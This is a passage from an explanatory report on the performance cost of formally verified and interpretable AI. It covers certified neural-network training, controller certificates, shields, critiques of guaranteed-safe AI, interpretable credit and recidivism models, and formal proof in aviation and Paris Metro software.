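The gap between the two columns understates the loss in accuracy, because the training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Conventional networks classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A network trained for protection against changes of 8 levels is therefore almost 40 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, and its protection can be proven for only about a third of them.

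Part of the performance loss comes from the verifier. The wider network has better ordinary accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. If all of those images were proven safe, the wider network would reach 74.6% certified accuracy and the narrower one 72.6%. A more powerful verifier might therefore reverse their ranking on certified accuracy without any change to the networks.

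Certified training penalises a network whenever the computed bounds are too loose to rule out a mistake. The developer chooses how heavily to weigh this penalty against ordinary errors. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched automatically across the whole range of choices. They often found settings that beat published results on both ordinary and certified accuracy, so some of the reported performance loss came from poor tuning. But once they had tuned older methods equally well, recent progress looked much smaller than previously reported, especially for larger changes to the input.

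Another approach is to design the network so that it is easy to bound. Suppose a classifier answers yes when its score is positive and no otherwise, and changing the input alters the score by at most K times the size of the change. If the score is 0.5, no change smaller than 0.5/K can flip the answer. In an ordinary ten-layer network where each layer could double a change, K could be 1,024, and the guarantee would cover only changes below about 0.0005. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build every layer so that it cannot amplify a change, which keeps K at 1.

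Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters and improved little when made larger. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion, and its results were still improving with size. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points over earlier designs. So size need not prevent a proof if engineers design the network for it. But the proven property is still very narrow, because a proof that small changes to an image will not alter its label does not establish that the label was right.

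### Certificates for controllers

A controller acts repeatedly, so its developers need to bound a whole sequence of states. The barrier function in the microgrid did this for a system without randomness. If gusts of wind can push a drone in any direction, it may be impossible for any controller to rule out a crash completely, so engineers instead use a supermartingale, a quantity that on average never rises from one step to the next.

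If a gambler starts with £1, cannot go into debt, and plays only games that are fair or favour the casino, her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, she would have more than £1 on average, which such games do not allow. Engineers apply the same reasoning to a drone by looking for a function V of its state that is never negative, starts at 1 or less, does not rise on average, and is at least 20 in every crash. If they find one, the probability that the drone ever crashes is at most 5%, however long the flight lasts.

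*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that trains the controller and a function of this kind together. The function also has to show that the system reaches its target, because a system can be safe without doing its task, like a drone that never takes off. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) uses separate parts of the certificate for safety and progress. One part keeps the system within a region that acts as a "safety net", and the other proves that the system makes progress there.

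Long tasks weaken the guarantee. If a robot must complete five stages and each has a proven success rate of 95%, the simplest calculation gives a guarantee of only 0.95^5, or about 77%, for the whole task. To guarantee 95% overall, each stage would need about 99%. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that breaks a task into stages, certifies only those the overall goal needs, and derives a tighter bound for them. The robot may still succeed far more often than the proven minimum, but a customer who pays for the guarantee can rely only on that minimum.

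The quadrotor in the competition gives a rough idea of the computing time. Its certificate is a Lyapunov function, whose value is like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the controller always makes this value fall, the drone must settle where the value is lowest. Nothing in this model is random, so a successful proof covers every state in the region with certainty. The organisers set 80 problems, each covering a band of states, and allowed an average of under 30 seconds per problem. That is quick enough for engineers to redo the proof whenever they retrain the controller.

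Training a controller for verification can also enlarge the region in which it is provably stable. Shi and colleagues, in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (2024), trained a quadrotor controller by repeatedly splitting the regions where stability was hardest to prove. Their controller took less than a fifth as long to verify as an earlier one, and its provably stable region was at least 16 times as large.

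The competition version replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. This makes the proof easier, but an engineer would still have to bound the difference between that network and a real drone.

### Backup controllers and shields

Damare and colleagues' microgrid used a simplex architecture, which pairs an unproven controller with a verified backup. The performance loss in such a design depends on how often the backup takes over and how much worse it performs. If the backup runs 4% of the time and performs half as well as the main controller, the system loses 2% of its performance.

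In *SOTER* (2019), Desai, Ghosh and colleagues measured this trade-off with surveillance drones. On one short course, the unproven controller finished in 10 seconds but could crash, while the safe controller took 24 seconds. A system that switched between them took 14 seconds, 40% longer than the unproven controller and 42% less than the safe one. In much longer simulations, the system used the unproven controller more than 96% of the time. A few crashes still occurred because the computer did not always run the backup in time, so the safety guarantee also depended on timing.

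A shield blocks individual actions that could lead to a state from which harm is unavoidable. Software finds these actions before the AI system runs by analysing a model of the task. The system remains free to choose among the other actions. For example, a shield might stop a warehouse robot from entering a narrow aisle while a forklift is approaching from the far end.

Shields can improve performance, particularly while an AI system is learning by trial and error. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues tested this on Pac-Man in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). Their shield blocked moves that were too likely to get the player caught by a ghost. The learner needed orders of magnitude fewer games to learn, since it no longer wasted most of them on fatal mistakes. The shield needed a model of how the ghosts moved but not of how to score well. Jansen and colleagues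 also warned that an overly strict shield can prevent the learner from making any progress.

These results are encouraging for verified AI in control rooms and vehicles, where good backups often exist, but they come from small tasks with clear rules. A backup is also most likely to take over when a system is under stress, which on a power grid may be when good control matters most.

### What a cautious model costs

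All of these methods need a world model, and for the proof to hold in reality, the model must include everything that could happen. Engineers who are unsure how large an error could be have to assume a large one, and each overestimate rules out actions that would have been safe.

Suppose a power line can carry 1,000 megawatts (MW) without overheating. A controller schedules the flow an hour ahead, and three errors could push the actual flow above the schedule: up to 40 MW from demand, 40 MW from solar output and 20 MW from faulty measurements. In the worst case they add up to 100 MW, so any schedule up to 900 MW is safe.

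Suppose the engineers have too little data to establish those limits and double each one to be sure. The assumed errors in the model then add up to 200 MW, so the verifier rejects every schedule above 800 MW. A schedule of 850 MW would have been safe, but nobody can prove it. If each megawatt-hour sent through the line saves £20 and the line is always in demand, the lost 100 MW costs about £17.5 million a year. Better data would recover that money without any improvement in the AI.

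Adding up the worst cases is itself cautious, because all three errors rarely peak together. If they are independent and follow a bell curve, and each limit is three standard deviations, the equivalent limit for their sum is √(40² + 40² + 20²), or 60 MW. The operator could then schedule 940 MW at a small, known risk. A specification that allows some risk can therefore sacrifice much less performance than one that allows none, but only if the errors are independent. They might not be, because a storm could upset demand and solar output at the same time.

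Even the 800 MW limit would be an improvement if cautious human operators now stop at 750 MW.

Errors also build up over time. If a battery's charge can drift from the forecast by 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) each hour, a day-long plan has to hold 240 MWh in reserve, while a plan that the controller rechecks every hour needs only 10 MWh. Similarly, Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that simplex designs look only a couple of steps ahead, so the model can be rough about the distant future.

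She also gives an example from biology in which caution has an obvious drawback. A safety check could reject any virus whose proteins might help it enter a human cell, without simulating what happens afterwards. But it would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed criticism of such models in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that a proof about the physical world can be no better than the model and measurements behind it. He expects strong guarantees against most serious AI threats to remain out of reach in the near term.

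Dickson's main example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. He reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for around 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

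Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a modeller would also need data on their starting condition. Dickson adds that a customer cannot easily confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. He argues that better AI might help find proofs but would help much less with models and data. The record since then partly supports him, because AI has reduced the work of proving things far more than the work of deciding what to prove.

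Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI reply that he sets the standard too high. Agustín Martínez Suñé points out that the approach does not rely on a zero failure rate, because a specification can limit the probability of harm instead. Ammann argues that a model needs to be true but not exact. For example, a model that can only establish that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof, even if it cannot predict the exact temperature. Such a model can also work with less complete data about starting conditions.

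Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, compares the problem to building bridges in the discussion below Dickson's essay. Engineers cannot simulate every atom of a bridge, but they have reliable rules and know when those rules apply. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of American bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

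Another participant objected that those rules work because the engineers want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably find a design that obeyed every rule and still collapsed. This is a serious problem for AI, since an optimiser may find gaps in a model without intending harm. Omohundro agrees that current engineering rules would not withstand powerful adversaries and wants proofs that cover every attack open to them, but someone would still have to list the possible attacks.

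Omohundro's stronger reply is to choose an easier specification. Dickson assumes that a safe DNA synthesiser would have to predict the effect of every sequence on the human body. Omohundro would instead have the machine refuse any sequence that a trusted authority had not signed. Engineers could prove much of this behaviour with existing methods. But researchers would have to wait for approval of harmless new sequences, which is the same kind of loss as the unused capacity on the power line.

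Dickson is right that nobody can prove a general claim such as "this system will never harm anyone". His argument is weaker against limited claims about well-understood machinery, where a cautious model can be good enough and the performance lost by using it can be measured. Neither side in this debate could cite a deployed system, so it is still unclear for which tasks that loss is acceptable.

### Work that nobody can specify

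The two sides agree that chatbots are poorly suited to safety proofs. Ammann doesn't consider guaranteed-safe AI a promising way to build them, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular people will do. Dickson notes that true statements and genuine photographs can mislead out of context, so a verifier could not detect misinformation by checking facts alone.

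Much office work has the same difficulty. Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to answer a customer's complaint. A good reply is accurate and tactful, and does not promise more than the company can deliver. Its success depends partly on how the customer reacts to it. No one has a world model that predicts that reaction, or a formal definition of tact. The same is true of advising a client, negotiating a contract or deciding which of two job applicants to interview.

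Some limits on office work are easy to specify. A company could prove that its assistant never pays a supplier missing from an approved list, or never sends a file outside the company without permission. A checker between the assistant and the payment system could enforce the first rule with almost no loss of performance, whatever model the assistant used. But the checker could not detect a dishonest invoice from an approved supplier or a bad price negotiated by the assistant.

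The problem remains when a language classifier is added. One benchmark in the verification competition uses small networks that recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, or asks for medical advice. Researchers reworded each question in many ways, converted the versions into numbers and drew a box around them. A verifier then tried to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Another wording of the same question could still fall outside the box, where the proof would not apply.

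In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that such software can outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, companies will keep using general-purpose AI for those tasks and will need some other way to make it safe.

A reader of Ammann's essay asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used powerful AI only where they could formally verify its answers, and nobody in the discussion offered an estimate. That fraction affects the size of the market for verified AI more than a few points of lost accuracy do, because buyers cannot get a proof for a task that has no specification.

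## Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

Long before the debate about proof, many researchers assumed that interpretable models, which a person can follow from input to answer, must be less accurate than opaque ones. On tables of meaningful data, such as credit records, the loss of accuracy has usually been modest. Accurate interpretable models have been harder to build for images and language, and the best interpretable language models are still far behind the frontier.

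### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is often a myth. Her claim is mainly about structured data, that is, tables whose columns already mean something to an expert. On such data, she argues, simple models often do about as well as neural networks or boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones.

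Rudin also objects to the usual alternative of training an opaque model and then building a second model to explain it. If the explanation matches the opaque model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. An explanation that always matched could replace the opaque model.

Her technical argument is that when data is limited, many different models usually have close to the best accuracy. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. That makes a simple model worth looking for but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

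Interpretability can even improve accuracy. Rudin helped predict electrical failures in New York City from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But because the team could read the models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved predictions significantly.

### Three rules against COMPAS

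COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
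3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that such lists were right 66.5% of the time on average across ten separate test sets, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Results varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so the two methods were equally accurate for practical purposes.

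To build a list, CORELS minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The penalty λ sets how much each extra rule counts against a list. In this test it was 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm uses theorems to discard large groups of lists that cannot be the best. On the Florida data, it took under a minute to find the best list and prove that no other was better.

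COMPAS is a weak point of comparison, though, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is good evidence against paying for a secret formula, but it doesn't test the most complex models. Rudin cites other studies that tested such models, and they also found little difference in predicting rearrest. Since both methods are wrong about a third of the time, the records may contain little that a more complex model could use.

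Complexity also creates data-entry errors. If staff make a mistake in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

Rudin's group used a similar method to build a scoring system that predicts arrest within three years of release. For example, people gain a point for having at least two prior arrests, gain another for being aged 18 to 24, and lose one for being 40 or older. A total score of s means an estimated risk of 1/(1 + e^(1 − s)). A judge could work out on paper that a 23-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2 and has an estimated risk of 73%.

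### The credit-scoring challenge

In 2018, FICO, the company behind the main US credit score, held a competition to predict who would repay a home-equity loan. It told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but some submitted interpretable models instead.

One entry had only two rules, each with three conditions. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO also showed data scientists explanations of each model and asked them to predict its decisions, and this entry got the highest score. The two-point loss in accuracy is small, but it would mean about 2,000 more mistakes in every 100,000 applications.

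A slightly more complex model seems to have avoided even that loss. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that divides an applicant's data into meaningful groups, gives each group a risk score and combines the scores. The researchers reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. Rudin was one of them, so this was not an independent test of her argument, but FICO gave the model a prize.

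The group's software can also support a decision with a rule. In one example from *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the model rated an applicant high-risk, and the software found a rule that covered the applicant and 700 earlier cases, all of which the model had also rated high-risk. The rule accurately describes the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that those 700 people failed to repay.

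### Additive models on hundreds of tables

Two datasets cannot settle a general question, so larger comparisons are better evidence. Most of them involve generalised additive models, which have the form

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve a person can inspect on a chart, showing the effect of one column, such as income or age. Some versions add terms for pairs of columns. The explainable boosting machine, a popular version, builds its curves from many small corrections, one column at a time.

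*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons on real tabular datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more columns, but their advantage had narrowed over time.

*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark that rates methods on the Elo scale used in chess, gives a less favourable picture. The explainable boosting machine scored 1,292 and LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, scored 1,532. A 240-point lead means LightGBM should do better on about 80% of datasets, but the margins were much smaller than that suggests. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14.4% less error than the explainable boosting machine and 8.3% less than LightGBM. Very roughly, the explainable boosting machine's error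 would be 10.7% where LightGBM's was 10%.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a new additive model on 300 datasets. The model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. However, it uses every pair of columns, so a table with 30 columns produces 435 pairs to inspect as well as 30 single effects, which few people would find easy to follow.

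Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested their additive model on unfamiliar conditions by training it without one region of the data and then testing it on that region. Both their model and LightGBM performed worse there, but the additive model's performance fell less on 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison. They measured performance as the share of variation a model explains, where 1 is perfect. The additive model's average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets account for much of that, and the median was about 0.12. Many of the other datasets were excluded from the comparison because both models failed in the unfamiliar region. Even so, the result is encouraging for systems such as grid controllers, which need to work in conditions that are rare in their records.

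Opaque models have since improved. Foundation models for tables are neural networks trained on many tables that can then make predictions about a new one without further training. *TabAbax* (2026) gives ratings from October 2026 for 41 methods on 142 datasets. The leading method scored 1,429, LightGBM 1,150 and the best linear model 908. At those ratings, the leader should beat LightGBM on about 83% of datasets. The list includes no additive model, but any that still trails LightGBM would be further behind the leader than it was behind the best methods of 2025. The accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models can therefore widen even when interpretable models don't get worse.

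Training time is another drawback of some interpretable methods. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the simplest models took significantly longer to train. The extra time matters less to a hospital that trains a model once than to a company that retrains one every night.

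### Concept bottlenecks

Unlike a table, a photograph has no columns of meaningful features. An expert can learn nothing from the brightness of a single pixel, so a network has to learn useful features from the pixels. A concept bottleneck model makes the network use named features. One part of the network turns a photograph of a bird into scores for concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and another part predicts the species from those scores alone. If the second part is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of the concept scores. A user who notices a wrong score can correct it and get a new prediction.

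Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 and tested it on 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. An ordinary network identified about 82.5% of the birds correctly. The bottleneck model identified about 80% with its two parts trained together and 76% with them trained separately. On knee X-rays, a bottleneck model with only ten concepts was at least as accurate as an ordinary network, probably because doctors already knew which features mattered.

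Later versions recovered accuracy by passing more information to the final prediction. Concept embedding models, from 2022, describe each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. Others add a channel for information the named concepts don't cover. Both changes make the explanation less complete, because some of the information behind a prediction isn't tied to a named concept.

Rudin's group tried a different kind of explanation for images. Its networks compare parts of a photograph with parts of their training pictures, so one might identify a sparrow because its throat resembles the throat in a training picture. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on. The accuracy an interpretable image model loses therefore depends partly on what people will accept as an explanation.

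### Language models

In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company Guide Labs announced a language model with eight billion parameters that uses the bottleneck and can trace its output to the prompt, to human-readable concepts and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Software labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model produces a word, a layer splits each possible word's score into contributions from up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones, plus a remainder. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

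Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of seven or eight billion parameters. The averages for the other models below are calculated from their results.

| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the others | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
| After training to follow instructions, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

The base model is 11% below the average, though Madsen and colleagues point out that its rivals used 2 to 16 times as much computing for training. The gap grows to 26% for the version that follows instructions, which is closer to what customers use. The rivals are also old, and most came out in 2023 or 2024.

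These scores combine the effect of interpretability with the effect of less training. To separate the two, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. The layer had a small effect that stayed constant with scale. It holds 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and they expect a similar layer to take up less than 1% of a frontier model. This is the most hopeful evidence in the field, but nobody has tested the layer at frontier scale.

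Steerling-8B is far behind frontier models. It scored 29.5% on GPQA, the science exam, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheap models in Roodman and Bye's price comparison, scored about 75% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the same exam.

In the forum post *Steerling-8B*, one reader worried that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no effect on its decisions. The model's design partly addresses this objection, because the concepts' contributions are part of the calculation that produces each word. However, the labels may not fit the concepts, since Steerling-8B scored about 3.8 out of 5 on a measure of how well they matched. The concept layer also doesn't explain how the rest of the network, which has 96% of the parameters, arrived at those concepts.

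Making the inside of a language model readable has required much more training. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a model that allows only a few features to be active at a time in every layer. The model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, needed 20 billion tokens of training to match an ordinary model trained on 3 billion. Mack, Tou and colleagues estimate that reaching the same ability takes 8 to 14 times the resources.

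Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI went further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small models on Python code with up to 999 of every 1,000 connections set to zero. They could then trace complete mechanisms, such as the one that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. Another mechanism counted brackets by averaging a signal over the whole text. The researchers predicted that long lists would dilute this signal and cause mistakes, which they did, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

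Mack and colleagues cite an estimate that such models cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to train as ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. Across these three projects, the cost rises steeply as a person can follow more of the computation.

### Who chose interpretable models?

Interpretable models have not become standard, despite their good accuracy. Lenders have used them most consistently. *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (Unceta, 2018) describes logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, as widely established in the industry. FICO gave interpretability as one of its main reasons for using logistic regression. But Unceta also worked on a way for the Spanish bank BBVA to keep more complex models by training interpretable ones to copy their decisions. As Rudin points out, such copies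 may not always match the original.

Hospitals have used both interpretable and opaque models. Doctors had created hundreds of simple scoring systems by 2018, but Rudin saw a trend towards opaque models, particularly for reading scans and monitoring patients, where there is too much data for people to process. She gives the example of a network meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which describes the X-ray machine rather than the patient.

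US courts kept using COMPAS even though a free list of rules was as accurate. Rudin explains this mainly by commercial incentives. A company can charge for a secret score with 130 factors, but would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. The company also doesn't suffer the consequences when a mistake keeps someone in prison. Interpretable models take more expertise to build, and many organisations have nobody who can build them. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) adds that many practitioners don't want to risk losing accuracy and prefer to add explanations afterwards.

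The seL4 kernel has had a similar problem. It is free and fast, but most companies still choose something else. Rudin proposed that anyone who introduces an opaque model for an important decision should have to report how accurate an interpretable one would be. A similar rule for verified AI would let buyers see the safety tax before deciding whether to accept it.

### From interpretable models to proven bounds

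Interpretability makes some proofs easy. Anyone can read the four rules from Florida and check that an additional prior offence never changes a prediction from "arrest" to "no arrest". But a model is not safe or fair just because people can read it or prove something about it. The rule lists were wrong a third of the time and, like COMPAS, they wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black people than for white people. A system can also have a proven bound without being interpretable, as in Damare and colleagues' microgrid, where nobody needs to understand the neural network.

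Rudin's argument about the many models with nearly the best accuracy could still apply to provable models. If many controllers run a power grid almost equally well, one of them may be easy to verify. This is most plausible when the inputs are quantities engineers already understand, such as voltage and demand. It is less convincing for images, where certification has reduced accuracy more than concept bottlenecks have. For open-ended language, a proof would also need a specification, which a concept layer does not supply.

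Interpretable models may also compete with verified ones. The supply-chain staff HASH interviewed wanted to trace an AI system's reasoning, and an additive model might satisfy them at a much lower cost than a proof. A grid operator who needs a guarantee would still have to pay for a proof.

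## When have safety rules made buyers pay for proof?

A grid operator can decide for itself whether a guarantee is worth the money. An airline or metro operator has less choice, because it cannot carry passengers until an authority has certified the aircraft or the signalling. Applicants for certification have to provide evidence about their software, so they can compare a proof with the tests and reviews it could replace, which may be very expensive, whereas buyers in an unregulated market are often comparing it with doing nothing.

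Certification has helped create a market for proof in aviation and rail. But the standards rarely require proof, most certified software still relies on testing, and some of the strongest demand has come from companies with no regulator to satisfy. The AI rules of December 2026 do even less to encourage proof.

### What aviation authorities want

European and American authorities accept DO-178C, an industry standard, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. It assigns software a level based on the worst effect a failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

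| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground, the wheels are spinning and the pilot has pulled a lever. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests can satisfy the level A rule: one with every condition true, and three that each make a different condition false. A decision with ten such conditions has 1,024 combinations and needs only 11 tests, so even the strictest level requires testing only a sample of the combinations.

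The tests are still expensive. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. If the other work costs £1 million, verification could cost £7 million, and a method that cut that by 10% would save £700,000.

### How a proof replaces a test

Airbus began replacing some tests with proofs in 2002. The standard at the time, DO-178B, mentioned formal methods only as an "alternative method", so Airbus had to justify them to the authorities itself. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) calls this "not a trivial matter" for the A380 airliner. General guidance arrived in late 2011 with DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C that lets formal proof replace some tests.

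A developer who uses this option no longer has to measure how much of the proven code the tests exercise. Moy and Ledinot list what the developer must show instead:

- The proof covers every requirement, and each assumption behind it, such as the range of values a sensor can send, is justified.
- The requirements give an output for every possible input condition.
- The outputs depend only on the inputs that the designers intended.
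- The program has no code without a purpose. A person has to check this, because no practical tool can find all such code.

Level A usually also requires engineers to compare the source code with the compiled program. Airbus's newer process avoids this step by using the CompCert compiler, whose own proof covers the translation.

In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, Souyris, Wiels and colleagues expect that authorities will always require tests on real hardware to check that the software and the computer work together. Aircraft makers often develop both from scratch, so these tests also find faults in the computer.

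### What Airbus and Dassault saved

At Airbus, an engineer first writes a contract for each small function, stating the conditions its inputs will meet and the conditions its outputs must then meet. The engineer then writes the function in C, and a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract.

*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) describes the first two years of an expanded version of this process. About 60 developers used it on three new products with 3,315 C functions. They proved 98.5% of the functions and tested the rest. They had to supply extra facts about loops for 10% of the functions and finish some proofs by hand for 2.3%. Each developer needed 12 days of training. The authority accepted the plans, and Airbus made the process compulsory for all new avionics software it develops in-house.

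Airbus has published much less about the money it saved. It wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification (checking functions one at a time) by 75%. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues report in *Formalise to automate* that the process had not yet met this target. They were confident of a 50% gain but had no definite measurements. If design and unit verification made up half of a project's cost, a 50% saving on them would reduce the total by a quarter. Moy and Ledinot report that proving functions took less effort overall than testing them, mainly because proof made maintenance easier, but they give no figure for Airbus.

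Dassault Aviation used proof experimentally on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. Engineers wanted to check that abnormal inputs could not push internal values out of range. Doing this by hand took about a person-month for each release. Setting up an automatic analysis also took about a person-month, but the engineers could then repeat it with little effort. The automatic analysis would therefore save roughly one person-month on every release after the first, or about 19 person-months over 20 releases.

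The company had never used tests for this job, so the saving came from replacing human analysis. Most of the people who reported these results work for the manufacturers or tool vendors. Airbus's decision to make the process compulsory is better evidence than their forecasts, because a manufacturer is unlikely to impose a method that makes its own projects more expensive.

### The driverless trains of Paris

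The railways have a similar scheme, with safety integrity levels (SILs) that run from 1 to 4. Level 4 covers functions such as stopping a train before it hits another. For years, the European standard EN 50128 set the rules for railway software. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), also called EN 50716, replaced it. The Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024), sets 30 October 2026 as the date for withdrawing the old standard.

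RATP, the operator of the Paris Metro, used formal methods before either standard existed. In the 1980s, it was preparing to introduce SACEM, a computer system that prevents collisions, on a busy commuter line. The software had more than 60,000 lines, and engineers became worried about its safety. They built a formal model of the finished code and found about 20 unsafe scenarios, according to *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017). They corrected them all before the system entered service in 1989.

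RATP then helped turn the B method into an industrial tool. In this method, engineers start with an abstract model and refine it step by step into a program, with a proof at each step. The first model might contain only the position of the nearest obstacle and a limit that the train must not pass. The safety rule is

limit ≤ obstacle.

For every operation that changes the limit, the engineer must prove a small theorem, called a proof obligation, that the rule still holds afterwards. If an operation moves the limit forward by a distance d, the engineer has to prove that limit + d ≤ obstacle. The proof fails unless the operation first checks that there is enough room, so the engineer finds a missing check before the final code exists. A later model might divide the track into numbered sections. The engineer then proves that this more detailed model does only what the abstract one allows. Finally,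 software translates the last model into an ordinary programming language.

Line 14 opened in 1998 as a driverless metro line, and its safety-critical software came entirely from B models. Mentré (2014), in *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, compares it with a later shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris:

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| End of project | 1998 | 2006 |
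| Lines of Ada code produced | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed human help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Time spent on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

Human proof work per line of code fell by almost two-thirds between the projects. Other line counts differ, and Bonvoisin gives 150,000 lines of Ada for line 14. The times also exclude writing the models, which for line 14 ran to more than 110,000 lines of B. On New York's Canarsie subway line, engineers spent 28 person-months formalising the requirements, nine refining them into code, nine on proof and nine on tests. Half the labour therefore went into the specification, the part of the work that AI has reduced least.

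Engineers who work with the B method report that neither testing nor service revealed a bug in line 14's proven software after the proof was complete. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) still presents the line as a success after 25 years. CLEARSY sells the main B tool, so it has an interest in the claim, but a serious failure on a busy driverless line would have been hard to hide. It's unknown how many bugs careful testing alone would have left, because nobody built the same software without proofs for comparison.

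Siemens used B again for the control system of line 1, which RATP converted to driverless trains without closing the line. But RATP found B unsuitable for interlocking, the equipment that prevents two trains from receiving conflicting routes. The language was too unfamiliar to signalling engineers, and no supplier used it for interlocking. RATP instead chose tools that automatically search for unsafe states. Since 2010, it has also used its own proof tools to check suppliers' software, regardless of what tests the suppliers have run.

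### Did the rules cause the proofs?

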